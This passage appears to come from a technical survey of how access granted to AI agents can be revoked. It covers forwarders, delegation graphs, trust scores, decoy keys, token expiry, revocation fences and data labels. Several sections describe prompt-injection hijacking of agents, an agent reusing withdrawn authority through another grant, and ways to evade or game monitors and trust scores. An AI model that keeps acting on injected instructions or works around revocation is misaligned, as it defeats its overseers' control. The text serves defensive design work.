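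Dividing the budget is also the simplest option when agents belong to different organisations. Mara's company can give another company's agent a fixed share and treat it as spent. If both companies buy from the same shop, the shop can enforce the total, provided it recognises repeated orders and reports what happened to them. Zhu and Wang find that if the only evidence of spending is the other agent's report, the ledger can stay consistent while actual spending exceeds the limit.

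Combined powers are harder to control across organisations, because neither company has the full history. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges that its rule can't follow data passed to an unrelated party. Mara's company can still check what leaves its own systems and withhold data it doesn't want the other company's agents to send on.

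## Who should lose access when one delegation is withdrawn?

Suppose Mara's assistant has given the analyst access to the contract folder, the analyst has passed that access to a helper, and the assistant now wants to withdraw it. If the assistant handed over a plain copy of its capability, it has no good way to do this. Redell (1974) observed in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* that sending the receiver a weaker replacement doesn't help, because the receiver can keep the old capability and may have given copies to other programs. The system would have to suspend everything else and search every program's memory to find all the copies. The folder's owner could invalidate every existing capability for the folder by changing its internal identifier, but that would also cut off every other agent that uses the folder.

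### The revocable forwarder

Redell's solution is a forwarder. Like a wrapper, it stands between the analyst and the folder, but the assistant keeps the right to change the capability inside it. To withdraw access, the assistant empties the forwarder. The analyst and the helper still have their references and any copies, but these no longer lead to the folder. The assistant can also swap in a weaker capability, for example to reduce read and write access to read-only halfway through the task.

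Like wrappers, forwarders can form chains. If the analyst creates its own forwarder for the helper, either the assistant or the analyst can revoke the helper's access. The assistant can also create a separate forwarder for each sub-agent and withdraw each one independently.

When the forwarder is an ordinary program, which Redell calls a caretaker, each request requires an extra call, and the receiver has to address the caretaker instead of the folder. Redell therefore designed revocation into the capability mechanism itself. Miller and colleagues later used the caretaker pattern to rebut the belief that capabilities can't be revoked. In *Comparing capability systems*, Karp and Miller (2026) discuss designs that include OAuth-style random tokens, and Karp notes that any capability system can use caretakers.

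### seL4's derivation tree

An operating system can also keep track of the copies itself. seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose code has machine-checked proofs of correctness, stores capabilities for programs and records which capability each new one came from in a "capability derivation tree". When a program revokes a capability, the kernel leaves that capability in place but deletes every capability derived from it, including those given to other programs. Requests therefore don't have to pass through a forwarder.

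This tree is usually shallower than the chain of delegations. An ordinary original capability can have only one level of derived copies, so copying a copy adds a sibling rather than a child. If the assistant held an original capability for the folder, the analyst's and the helper's copies would sit side by side below it. The assistant could revoke both at once, but the analyst couldn't revoke the helper's. A post on the developers' mailing list, *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, is about this case, where a program in the middle of a chain wants to withdraw what it passed on. The current manual still has the one-level rule, so the analyst would need to put a forwarder in front of the helper.

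### A sub-agent with two sources of access

Revoking a parent and everything below it works when all access comes from one giver. But suppose Mara has two orchestrators, a review assistant (A) and an audit assistant (B). Both give the contract folder to the same analyst (C), which passes it on to a helper (D):

Mara → A → C → D

Mara → B → C → D

Then A withdraws its grant to C. Redell considered a similar case and concluded that the receiver should lose the withdrawn capability but keep the one it got from the other giver. Forwarders make this possible because each capability has its own route to the folder.

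The problem arises in systems that withdraw access from an agent as a whole. In a tree cascade, the agent that received the withdrawn grant loses access along with every agent below it, so C and D both lose access even though B never withdrew anything. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation and points to a proposed passport system for agents that records only one parent for each agent and revokes by subtree.

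Liu and colleagues assume that an agent may keep its access as long as at least one unbroken chain of grants connects it to a root, meaning someone whose own access starts the graph, here Mara. When someone withdraws a grant e from the delegation graph G, the agents that should lose access are then

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to the roots by a chain of grants. The backslash removes from the first set every agent that is also in the second, leaving those that had access before the withdrawal but have no route afterwards. When A withdraws its grant to C, both sets contain C and D, so neither loses access. If Mara withdraws her grant to A, only A loses access.

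The calculation takes two passes through the graph. Liu and colleagues ran it in about two milliseconds on a graph of 2,000 agents. The system has to repeat it for each permission. If A had granted reading and writing but B only reading, C and D should keep the right to read and lose the right to write.

### The older answer from databases

Databases have used a version of this rule since the 1970s. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes its design for System R, an IBM research database whose users could grant each other access to tables and let recipients pass it on. A user who loses one grant keeps access if it also came from an independent source. Purdue University's *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a 2005 set of lecture slides, describes the mechanism as essentially unchanged in the databases of that time.

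Griffiths and Wade noticed that counting a user's remaining grants is not enough to decide whether the user should keep access. Suppose C passes access to D, and D passes it back to C. If C's original grant ends, C still has the grant from D, but D has access only because of C. Both would keep access indefinitely through each other's grants. The system must therefore check that a chain of grants leads back to the table's creator, as Liu and colleagues' formula does with the roots.

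The two rules differ when the order of grants matters. Griffiths and Wade define a revocation "as if" the grant had never happened. Imagine this sequence:

1. At 9:20, A gives C access.
2. At 9:25, C passes it to D.
3. At 9:30, B also gives C access.
4. At 9:35, A withdraws its grant.

Without A's grant, C would have had nothing to pass on at 9:25. The database rule removes grants that nobody could have made without the withdrawn one, so D loses access while C keeps it. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, both keep access, because the result depends only on which grants exist now. For agents, the database rule could interrupt a helper for no practical benefit, since C can grant D access again a moment later. However, requiring a new grant also gives C a chance to decide whether D should still have access.

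### Withdrawing two grants at once

If A and B both withdraw their grants to C, then C and D should lose access. But a system that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph finds that neither removes anyone's access, because C still has the other grant. Combining these results leaves C and D with access even though both grants have been withdrawn.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in random graphs of 80 agents. They sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants that all led to the same agent, and combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. These graphs were built to contain many shared agents, so the rate doesn't predict how often real systems would fail. The error is most likely during an emergency or at the end of a project, when people withdraw many grants together.

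The system can avoid this by removing all the withdrawn grants from the graph and then applying the formula once. It can also process the withdrawals in order, if it updates the graph after each one. In that case, withdrawing A's grant removes nobody, and withdrawing B's then removes C and D.

### When the cascade stops at an organisation's border

The opposite failure, which Liu and colleagues call under-revocation, leaves access in place that should have ended. Suppose A gives C access, and C passes it to an agent D at another company. If A withdraws its grant and neither C nor D has another source, both should lose access. But a cascade run by A's company may reach only the agents in that company's own records, in which case it removes C's access but not D's. Over-revocation interrupts legitimate work, but under-revocation is a security failure because an agent can keep using access that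 nobody currently authorises.

Ordinary revocation tools do not follow a chain of delegations into another organisation. An organisation withdraws an OAuth token at the server that issued it, and deleting a permission in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of computers, affects only one section of the installation.

The other company also needs a way to check which of its agents are affected. It may not trust A's company to tell it, and A's company may not want to reveal its entire delegation graph. In Liu and colleagues' design, the grantor's organisation signs each grant, and the receiver's organisation signs a list of all the grants each of its agents has accepted. A withdrawal notice names the agents that lose access and includes an unbroken chain of signed grants for each agent that keeps access.

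Without the receiver's list, the issuer of a notice could leave out B's grant to C and make C appear to have lost its last source of access. With the list, the checking software detected the missing grant in all 40 such attempts. The software also compares the notice with a signed list of all agents, so the issuer can't leave out an agent either.

Checking took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents, which is acceptable because it happens once per withdrawal, not on every tool call. The evidence is still about two thirds the size of the complete signed record, so the companies disclose much about which agents work together. The design also assumes that no organisation signs contradictory statements, and it doesn't determine how quickly the notice arrives.

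### Testing the rules on agent workflows

Liu and colleagues tested their rule on workflows built with LangGraph. They ran seven fixed types of workflow and 18 variations of a customer support workflow 20 times each, producing 500 traces, or records of a run. They counted a call from one agent to another as a delegation if the trace named both agents, their organisations and the permission involved. In 13 of the 25 workflows, at least one agent had more than one source of access.

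They then withdrew grants one at a time, 1,960 in total, and compared several rules:

| Rule for deciding who loses access | Correct results | Shared agents kept, out of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | 100% | 320 |
| Tree cascade | 35.7% | 0 |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | not reported |

The last column covers 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another source of access. The cascade within one organisation also missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct result included an agent in another organisation.

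The formula was guaranteed to score 100% because it defines which results count as correct. The useful finding is that even small workflows can have enough shared agents and outside organisations to make the simpler rules fail often. But Liu and colleagues chose those workflows, and the repeats are deterministic, so the evidence about how agents share access comes from 25 combinations, not 500 independent runs. Likewise, the 320 cases amount to about 16 different ones.

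Nobody in the test withdrew a grant for a real reason, so the results can't show how often companies withdraw one of several grants to an agent, or whether they would want the agent to continue when they do. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs contained a step with more than one incoming arrow. These arrows show the order in which a program can run its steps, so they don't necessarily represent access passed from one agent to another.

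### Must one grantor agree, or all of them?

Whether a tree cascade removes too many agents depends on what the grants mean. Liu and colleagues assume that any one grantor is enough for an agent to keep access. That assumption fits when two teams have each approved a shared analyst for their own work.

Other grants are valid only in combination. Suppose Mara's company lets an agent read the customer database only if the sales manager and the privacy officer both approve. If the privacy officer withdraws, the agent keeps its access under the formula because a route through the sales manager remains, although the sales manager could never have granted access alone. Under an all-grantors policy, the agent must lose access, along with any helper that depends on it. If the example with A, B, C and D used such a policy, the tree cascade would be right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these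 policies need a different formula.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, cover both kinds of policy by recording which sets of sources are sufficient. Each set contains only sources that it needs. An agent can keep its access if at least one set contains nobody who has withdrawn:

| Policy | Sufficient sets | If A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Any one grantor | {A}, {B} | access continues through {B} |
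| All grantors | {A, B} | access ends |
| Two of three grantors | {A, B}, {A, E}, {B, E} | access continues through {B, E} |

The delegation graph alone doesn't show which row applies, because two arrows leading to C look the same under every policy. Whoever makes the grants has to choose the policy at that time and store the choice with the grants.

The any-grantor policy makes access hard to end. Griffiths and Wade noted that a grantor can't predict whether a withdrawal will take effect further down the delegation chain, because it can't see what others have granted. The all-grantors policy gives every grantor a veto, so a single mistaken or hijacked orchestrator can stop work that several others rely on.

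Lena's mail thread is a difficult case. Suppose her assistant and Mara's both let the analyst read it, and Lena then withdraws her grant. Under the any-grantor policy, the analyst keeps access, which would probably surprise her. If the company lets each participant in a thread share it independently, Mara's grant is still valid. If it requires everyone's consent, Lena's withdrawal should end the analyst's access. Neither policy covers passages the analyst has already copied into the review.

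### The reason for the withdrawal

The right result can also depend on why someone withdraws access. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, compare an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused their access. It makes sense to keep the permissions that the first employee gave to colleagues and to delete those that the second gave. They build on a classification by Hagström and colleagues, in which the person revoking access makes three choices:

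- whether to override grants from other people;
- whether to remove access that the receiver has passed on;
- whether to block new grants to the same receiver.

*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) proposed a version of the second choice, a form of revocation that doesn't cascade.

If the analyst has finished its part but the helper is still working, it may be useful to remove only the analyst's access. With plain forwarders, the assistant can't do this without first giving the helper its own grant, because the helper's access runs through the assistant's grant to the analyst.

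If a hidden instruction has hijacked the analyst, the system should make the strictest choice in all three respects. Withdrawing only A's grant would let the hijacked analyst keep working under B's. Liu and colleagues accept that removing all of an agent's access is appropriate in cases such as a stolen key. Blocking new grants also matters, because B's orchestrator may not know about the attack and could restore the analyst's access within seconds.

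A badly defined revocation rule can make the result depend on timing. In one of Cramer and Casini's examples, A gives access directly to both B and C, then revokes B's access using the strongest cascading revocation. C normally keeps its access, but if B grants C the same access just before A revokes, C loses everything, including what it received from A. Agents working in parallel could easily trigger this by chance, and a hijacked B could do it on purpose to disable C.

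### Who may revoke?

In System R, grantors can revoke only what they granted themselves. In Redell's chains of forwarders, everyone who passed a capability along can cut off those further down. Redell rejected making each distributor an owner of the object, because an owner could revoke the access it gave but could also interfere with agents that got their access from somebody else. In Liu and colleagues' design, the grantor's organisation must sign the withdrawal, and the software rejected all 500 withdrawals signed by anyone else.

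These limits are useful because the power to revoke is a form of authority. A hijacked assistant that can withdraw only its own grants can disrupt its own sub-agents but not those of other teams. But the limits also prevent the review assistant from completely removing a hijacked analyst, because it can't cancel the audit assistant's grant. Someone above both assistants has to act. Mara can withdraw access from both, but that interrupts everything they do with the folder. A security team with a special right to block any agent could block the analyst alone.

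The right to override other people's grants needs safeguards. Cramer and Casini describe a user who receives this right and uses it to delete a legitimate grant. The owner later withdraws the right, but the victim doesn't regain access because no record of the deleted grant remains. Cramer and Casini recommend storing an overriding revocation as a separate block on top of the original grant. When the owner removes the block, or the right used to create it, the grant takes effect again.

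### Continuing one grantor's work under another's grant

When C keeps its access through B, it may still be working on a task for A. Suppose the review assistant asks the shared analyst to extract customer names from the contracts, then withdraws its grant because the request turns out to come from a hidden instruction. The analyst can still open the same contracts with the audit assistant's grant. If it continues the task, every file access passes the check, and the analyst is a confused deputy that uses the audit team's authority for the attacker's purpose. The formula for who keeps access can't prevent this because it applies to agents, not to their tasks.

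Zhu and Wang warn that keeping a shared agent in this way could "launder" the withdrawn authority through it. In their design, each piece of work records which set of grants it currently relies on. When someone withdraws one of those grants, the work can continue only if the system explicitly moves it to a sufficient set that doesn't include the withdrawn grant. The system must make a new authorisation decision and switch the work over in a single step, without changing the operation or its permitted effects. Helpers don't automatically move with the agent that created them.

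This makes the switch visible, but whether the new decision is right still depends on the policy. If the audit team's grant allows the analyst to read any contract for any purpose, the system may approve moving the attacker's task to it. A grant that names a purpose, as DelegateGuard's do, would give the system a reason to refuse. The system could also ask the audit assistant to confirm the task. The software around the model should track which task uses which grant, since a hijacked analyst could otherwise label the attacker's request as audit work.

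Griffiths and Wade proposed a related remedy for databases. A grantor can attach a label to a grant, and the receiver can pass the access on under the same label. If the grantor withdraws the grant, everyone who received access under that label loses that access, even if whoever passed it on also has the same access from somebody else. In the example, A could be certain that D loses the access C gave it on A's behalf. Capabilities behave this way by default, because each copy comes from one capability.

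A company can also avoid shared agents. Starting a sub-agent takes few resources, so each assistant could create its own analyst, and every agent would have one source of access. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a single-parent structure for agents that rewrite their own software. If someone revokes an ancestor's authority, every descendant that depends on that authority becomes ineligible, including any that were offline at the time. A descendant can continue only with a new grant from an independent source.

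With separate analysts, a tree cascade gives the right result, and the review assistant's tasks can't continue under the audit assistant's grant. But the two analysts may read the same contracts, and they can't build on each other's work. If they share a memory to avoid this, data can again pass from one team's task to the other's. Separation is also harder when another company runs the analyst as a service, because Mara's company can't tell whether that service keeps its customers' tasks and grants apart.

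## When does withdrawn access stop having effects?

At 10:00, Mara learns that a supplier's contract contained a hidden instruction and withdraws her assistant's access. At that moment the analyst is reading customer records, its helper has its own token, and the sender has queued an email to Ben for delivery at 10:05. Mara's decision changes a record at the server that issued the grant, but the analyst can keep reading until the database refuses its requests, and the email to Ben may go out even after that.

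### What should trigger a withdrawal?

A person can weigh the circumstances before withdrawing access, but first has to notice the problem. Software can react sooner if it has a clear signal, such as an agent's attempt to use a forbidden tool. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026), an Internet-Draft, matches the response to the cause. For a planned credential replacement, the system waits for a natural break in the work and leaves sub-agents alone. If an agent tries to exceed its grant, the system stops it at once, withdraws access from every agent below it, and resumes only with a human's approval. If an agent stops responding, sub-agents that still respond can continue while the system checks whether their access depends on that agent.

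A security event doesn't have to end all access. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish the operations an agent received, D, from those it may use at time t, E(t), and require

E(t) ⊆ D

Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B gives C permission to read and write. Under Khan and Syed's rules, if a monitor reports that A's security has weakened, C might keep reading but lose the right to write, even though C's credential hasn't changed. A problem at C can also restrict B's work on the same task without affecting B's other tasks. If a required security report is missing or out of date, the system refuses the operation. This prevents an attacker from keeping access by blocking the monitor's reports, but an accidental monitor failure also stops legitimate work. Khan and Syed illustrate the rules with worked cases, not experiments, and leave the detection of compromise to other software.

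In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys that honest users should have no reason to touch, although even signals that seem unambiguous sometimes cause false alarms. In a cloud test, a client's login to a fake server triggered an alert, and a gateway then blocked that client. Its next attempt to export records failed at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, although its token was still valid. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. The 303-millisecond figure comes from a single measurement and excludes any time before the attacker touched the decoy. In a different test, three attacking agents used a fake access key 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it.

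In a further run, an agent doing legitimate work found the fake key, used it instead of the real one in its own prompt, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating use of the fake key as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding reversibly, such as by blocking one client for 15 minutes. The decoys also prevented no additional thefts once Ghifiardi had closed the leak that exposed the real key. After that ordinary repair, all 40 attacks failed, 20 with the fake key in place and 20 without it. The models in these tests had only 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond to decoys differently.

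### Trust scores

A system can also combine many weaker signals into a score and withdraw access when the score falls too low. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, designed such a score to catch "sleeper" agents, which behave well until they have gained enough access to do harm. It covers five aspects of an agent: whether its statements are reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, and how it meets its social and institutional obligations. Each aspect has its own score:

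T = a / (a + b)

Here a counts passed checks and b counts failed ones. In their simulation, a pass adds 1 to a and a failure adds 3 to b, and both totals shrink by 1.5% before each new result so that old evidence fades. An agent that passes a fraction ρ of its checks settles at about

T* = ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ))

This gives 0.75 for an agent that passes 90% of its checks and 0.13 for one that passes 30%. The combined score stays close to the score for the weakest aspect, and unreliable statements also lower the scores for the other four. An agent keeps a permission only while its combined score and any individual scores the permission requires are above set thresholds.

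Nipu and colleagues simulated an agent whose behaviour remained cooperative while the reliability of its statements fell from about 90% to 30%. The system withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average. It would never have done so using a score based only on cooperative behaviour. The simulation used random passes and failures in place of a language model and real checks.

The paper reports no false-alarm rate, and its settings give some reason to worry about false alarms. A single failure lowers an aspect's score from 0.75 by only about 0.03 or 0.04, yet at least half of the simulated agents fell below the threshold of 0.55 within two steps. The combined score was therefore probably close to the threshold before the attack began. An honest agent that fails one check in ten could fall below it too.

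The score also depends on what the checks detect, so an attacker who knows what they measure can pass them and misbehave elsewhere. Someone could also deliberately lower an honest agent's score. For example, a supplier could plant contradictory figures in its contracts so that Mara's analyst keeps failing accuracy checks and loses access. The triple penalty that speeds up detection makes this easier. A low score is therefore a better reason to pause sensitive operations and ask a person than to remove an agent permanently.

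### How long can stale access last?

Once the issuer has recorded a withdrawal, the services that accept the analyst's token still have to stop accepting it. There are four common ways to arrange this:

- **Short expiry.** Every token stops working after a fixed time, and the issuer refuses to renew it.
- **A revocation list.** The issuer publishes a list of cancelled tokens, and each service regularly downloads it.
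- **An online check.** The service asks the issuer about the token when a request arrives, and may reuse the answer for a few seconds.
- **A heartbeat.** The token works only while a controller keeps sending fresh signals that renew it.

Suppose a hijacked analyst copies two customer records per second. Tokens last 10 minutes, services download the list every minute and reject one that is more than three minutes old, a service reuses an online answer for five seconds, and each heartbeat keeps a token alive for 30 seconds. Ignoring short transmission delays, the worst cases are:

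| Method | Longest time stale access survives | Records copied | If the service or agent loses contact with the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | one token lifetime: 10 minutes | 1,200 | the limit still holds, but honest agents can't renew |
| Revocation list | one download interval: 1 minute | 120 | up to 3 minutes, after which the service refuses everyone |
| Online check | the time an answer is reused: 5 seconds | 10 | the service refuses everyone, or accepts tokens it can't check |
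| Heartbeat | the life of one heartbeat: 30 seconds | 60 | access ends within 30 seconds, for honest agents too |

If a service accepts tokens without being able to check whether they've been revoked, or keeps using an old revocation list, only the tokens' expiry limits the damage. An attacker who can block the network can therefore keep using revoked access if the service is configured this way, or stop everyone's work if it is configured to reject tokens it can't check.

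These times start when the issuer records the withdrawal. If Mara's instruction never reaches the issuer, the issuer keeps renewing the analyst's token. Expiry also depends on accurate clocks, since a service whose clock is 20 seconds slow accepts a token for 20 seconds after it expires. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that access has ended, but only if the service has a trustworthy source of time and a known limit on clock error.

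A heartbeat is a form of short expiry with automatic renewal. Its advantage is that access also ends if the controller crashes, when there may be nobody left to withdraw it. Zhu and Wang cite a design of this kind by Deochake for large groups of agents. They add that neither heartbeats nor expiry stops a request that a service has already accepted.

A designer can use different methods for different actions. Sato allows up to 30 seconds for a withdrawal to reach every sub-agent within one region, but requires a check of the central registry immediately before any irreversible action. In Mara's case, the analyst could keep reading contracts for a few seconds after the withdrawal, but the mail service would check that her grant is still valid before accepting each new message.

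### When a service receives the notice but doesn't act on it

The issuer can also send a notice as soon as it records a withdrawal, instead of waiting for services to ask. This is fast when it works, but a successful delivery doesn't prove that anyone enforces the decision. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

- C0: the issuer records the withdrawal.
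- C1: it queues a notice.
- C2: a receiving server acknowledges the notice.
- C3: the receiving server verifies and saves it.
- C4: every gateway in front of a tool starts refusing the withdrawn access and confirms this.
- C5: no forbidden effect gets through any of those gateways during a set observation period.

Liu and colleagues built a system with eight gateways, each of which kept its own copy of the access grants. Two receiving servers each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one server and its gateways. That server still acknowledged and saved the notice, so the revocation looked successful to the issuer. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of the 225 calls reached the disconnected gateways, which accepted them all. After the researchers restored the connection, those gateways accepted none.

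The figure of 112 follows from how they assigned the calls, so a second installation gave the same number. Their general argument doesn't depend on that figure. Two runs can produce the same evidence from C0 to C3 even though every gateway refuses calls in one run and at least one gateway still accepts them in the other. No program that receives only that evidence can tell the runs apart.

Liu and colleagues also ran an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini that chose its next step after each result. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls it made after the withdrawal. With the blocked connection, the agent met no refusals that would make it stop, and the gateways accepted 344 calls, 145 of which changed files or a database.

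Withdrawn access can still have effects after every gateway has confirmed the withdrawal, because a call that a gateway admitted earlier may still take effect. In an audit of eight cases, treating C3 as the end gave seven false reports of completion, and treating C4 as the end gave five. The monitor therefore also requires evidence from the files and databases themselves, and a late confirmation can't erase a violation it has already recorded. However, the monitor covers only registered gateways. No protocol can notify a gateway that is unreachable, so the gateway also needs an expiry time or a heartbeat.

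A gateway's blocks also have to survive a restart. Ghifiardi's gateway kept them only in working memory, so a restart would erase them. Restoring an agent from a backup creates a similar problem, because the old copy may still contain a grant that someone has since withdrawn. Zhu and Wang would give the restored agent a new identity and require a new authorisation, even if its code is identical to the earlier version's. Any budget the earlier version spent would still count as spent.

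### Why stopping an agent doesn't stop its work

Mara might cancel the task as well as withdraw access. MCP's extension for long-running tasks lets a caller request cancellation, and A2A has a similar operation. According to Zhu and Wang, both depend on the remote agent's cooperation. In MCP, a cancelled task may take time to reach its final state, and A2A guarantees only an attempt to cancel. An acknowledgement from the remote agent confirms that it received or acted on the request, but work it started elsewhere may continue.

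Cancellation can fail even within one machine. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested it in several agent frameworks. A tool written to pause and give up control stopped cleanly in Python but continued when Python ran it on a separate worker thread. It also continued in Node.js, a JavaScript runtime, because Node.js can't interrupt this kind of chain of operations. Whether cancelling a call prevents its effect can therefore depend on details that the person who presses "stop" can't see. The paper proposes a gate outside the framework that checks each effect.

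The message to Ben could still go out at 10:05 even if the sender's program has exited, the mail service has acknowledged the cancellation, and the issuer has revoked the sender's token. The mail queue accepted the message before 10:00, and the worker that empties the queue uses the mail service's own login, so neither ending the program nor revoking the token stops it. The cancellation may have come too late. The sender could also have created a scheduled job or a second credential that keeps working after the sender's token ends.

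### A cut and a fence at every service

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that a withdrawn grant can't cause anything new. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. The root is again Mara. Her grant has a version number, say 7, and every task, token and queued message records the version it relies on. The withdrawal then goes through these steps:

1. The issuer retires version 7 in a single permanent entry, called the cut. From then on, nobody can use version 7 to create, pass on or widen access.
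2. Each service that can produce a protected effect installs a fence, an entry in its own log after which it refuses every request that relies on version 7.
3. Each service lists the requests it accepted before its fence and that were still unfinished at the cut or arrived after it, and issues a receipt for each.
4. The system accounts for work that was travelling between services.
5. A verifier combines this evidence and decides whether the withdrawal is complete.

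The fence stops the analyst from using a token it already has, which the cut alone doesn't do. While news of the cut is still spreading, a service counts an arriving request as accepted if it comes before the fence in that service's log, and refuses it otherwise. This avoids comparing the clocks of different companies.

The service has to check a fence at the last point where it can still refuse. If the mail service makes its final check when a message enters the queue, the message to Ben has already passed and goes out at 10:05. If it checks again just before sending, the fence stops the message. Mara's company can't add that second check to another company's mail service, but it could keep scheduled messages in its own queue and release them only when they are due.

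The fourth step accounts for jobs in transit between services. The database service might report no open work because it has just passed a job to an analysis service, which might also correctly report no open work because the job hasn't arrived. Zhu and Wang give every transfer its own identifier and require a record of what happened to it. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, since one lost job and one duplicated job could cancel out.

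*When Does Authorization End?* (2026) examines this problem at individual services. It proposes blocking new use of the withdrawn access and letting earlier requests finish before declaring the access ended. In the system it studied, this didn't interrupt unrelated work. It also warns that a correct proof can end too soon. For Kafka, software that stores streams of messages, a proof could cover every step up to the one that adds a message to the stream, and so miss the effect that matters.

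### Why the answer may be "indeterminate"

Zhu and Wang's verifier returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means every fence is in place and the system has accounted for all earlier requests and transfers. "Not quiescent" means the verifier found something still open, such as a job in transit. "Indeterminate" means it lacks the evidence to decide.

Suppose an outside analysis service has no fence, doesn't report its unfinished jobs and gives no reliable expiry time. A verifier can't tell from outside whether the service has no work left for Mara or has a job that will run tomorrow, so no verifier can always be right. Waiting doesn't change this, and Zhu and Wang never count a timeout as a success. If the service never comes back online, the answer may stay indeterminate forever. Mara's company can still limit the risk by blocking anything the service sends back.

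The answer "quiescent" also covers only services and routes that somebody has registered. Other work can continue under someone else's grant, including tasks that the system has properly moved to that grant. Effects remain if services accepted them before their fences took effect.

Zhu and Wang built a prototype with a file that stores the records and a separate program that tries to produce a late effect. The main comparison used an effect that the program had scheduled before anyone intervened:

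| Control | Tests | Result of the late attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | refused in both |
| Cut and fence, after a restart or with a process holding old records | 2 | refused in both |

Ten further tests covered cases such as a missing fence, a message in transit and a move to another person's grant. All 17 tests had the expected outcome. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways and recalculated the checksums so that mismatched checksums wouldn't reveal the changes. A separately written checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

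These results show that the prototype follows its rules in the chosen cases, and that the fence, not the timing of the cancellation, stopped the late effect. The prototype contacted no outside service, and its effects were harmless entries in a file. Zhu and Wang also prove that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent", provided that all routes to an effect go through registered checks and every service reports honestly. Real MCP servers, A2A agents and mail services would each need to support fences and receipts before they could be connected, and the tests don't show that existing ones do.

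### What no withdrawal can do

Withdrawing access doesn't show what happened to a request whose reply never arrived. Suppose Mara's assistant ordered a market report from an outside shop, and the connection failed at 9:59. Withdrawing access at 10:00 prevents the assistant from ordering again, but the company still doesn't know whether the shop accepted the first order. Zhou and Zhang note that even a shop that recognises repeated orders may not report whether the original went through. The company has to ask the shop or find another record of the outcome. Until it knows, it should keep the order on file as unresolved, with the grant that authorised it, and leave the money reserved.

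Someone checking whether withdrawn access still has effects may need that same access. If an assistant's login was the only way to see a shop's order history, removing the login also removes the easiest way to check. A separate read-only login for investigations would avoid this.

Sato's draft records every stopped session as clean, partial or unknown. A session can count as clean if the system stopped it before an irreversible action. If an agent never responded to the order to stop, its session counts as unknown. The draft treats unknown sessions as partial, which at least prevents a later agent from assuming that nothing happened.

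Withdrawing access doesn't undo completed actions either. The company may be able to cancel an order or send a correction, but Zhu and Wang treat this as separate work that needs its own authorisation. The hijacked assistant shouldn't do this work.

Withdrawing access also can't recall information that has already been shared. If agents hold copies of customer records, the company can stop the agents, delete their stored text and block them from sending anything, as long as they run on systems it controls. Which of those restrictions should apply to the review depends on how labels combine when an agent merges data. If the message has already reached Ben, Mara can ask him to delete it, but revoking her assistant's access won't remove it from his mailbox.

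## Who may see the result when data from several sources is merged?

Mara's review draws on the contracts, the customer database and her mail thread with Lena, but the sender's grant doesn't specify whether Ben may read what Lena wrote. A capability determines what its holder may do, and the analyst's capability to read the thread no longer controls the text once the analyst has read it. Restricting how the text is used after that requires a label, a tag that travels with data and records who may read it and which sources influenced it.

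*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) distinguishes the release of information from its propagation. Capabilities and access lists help control release, but they don't limit whom Ben tells about a file he may read. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) similarly criticized the access controls of the time, which governed immediate access to an object but not where its contents could go afterwards.

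Merging data requires both labels and capabilities. Without labels, the sender's permission to mail Ben lets it send him anything that another agent puts in the review. Agents can ignore those labels unless the system also uses capabilities and a reference monitor.

Labels also have to stay with data when it is stored. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and receives the request to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, the number is still unsafe on Tuesday. SPA therefore stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later task uses the result.

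### The join

Denning sorts information into security classes and writes A → B if information in class A may flow into class B. Anything computed from A and B belongs to their join, A ⊕ B. The join has to satisfy

A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B

so that the result is at least as restricted as each source. It also has to satisfy

if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

so that merging adds no restriction the sources didn't already have. If the result could be less restricted than a source, merging would be a way around the rules. A program that may not copy a secret number into a file could add zero to it and store the sum.

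Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in a system called FIDES. One form of their label has a set R of permitted readers and a set W of people who may have influenced the data. When an agent merges x and y, the result has

R = R(x) ∩ R(y)

W = W(x) ∪ W(y)

If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read the result of combining them. If the same groups could write to the two documents, any of the four may have influenced the result. An agent may send the result through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is allowed to read the result.

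Suppose the supplier wrote the contracts, the sales staff maintain the database, and Mara and Lena wrote the thread. The review's label then depends on which sources the analyst uses:

| Sources | Permitted readers | Possible influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, database and thread | Mara | supplier, sales staff, Mara, Lena |
| Contracts and database | Mara, Ben | supplier, sales staff |
| Contracts and thread | Mara, Lena | supplier, Mara, Lena |

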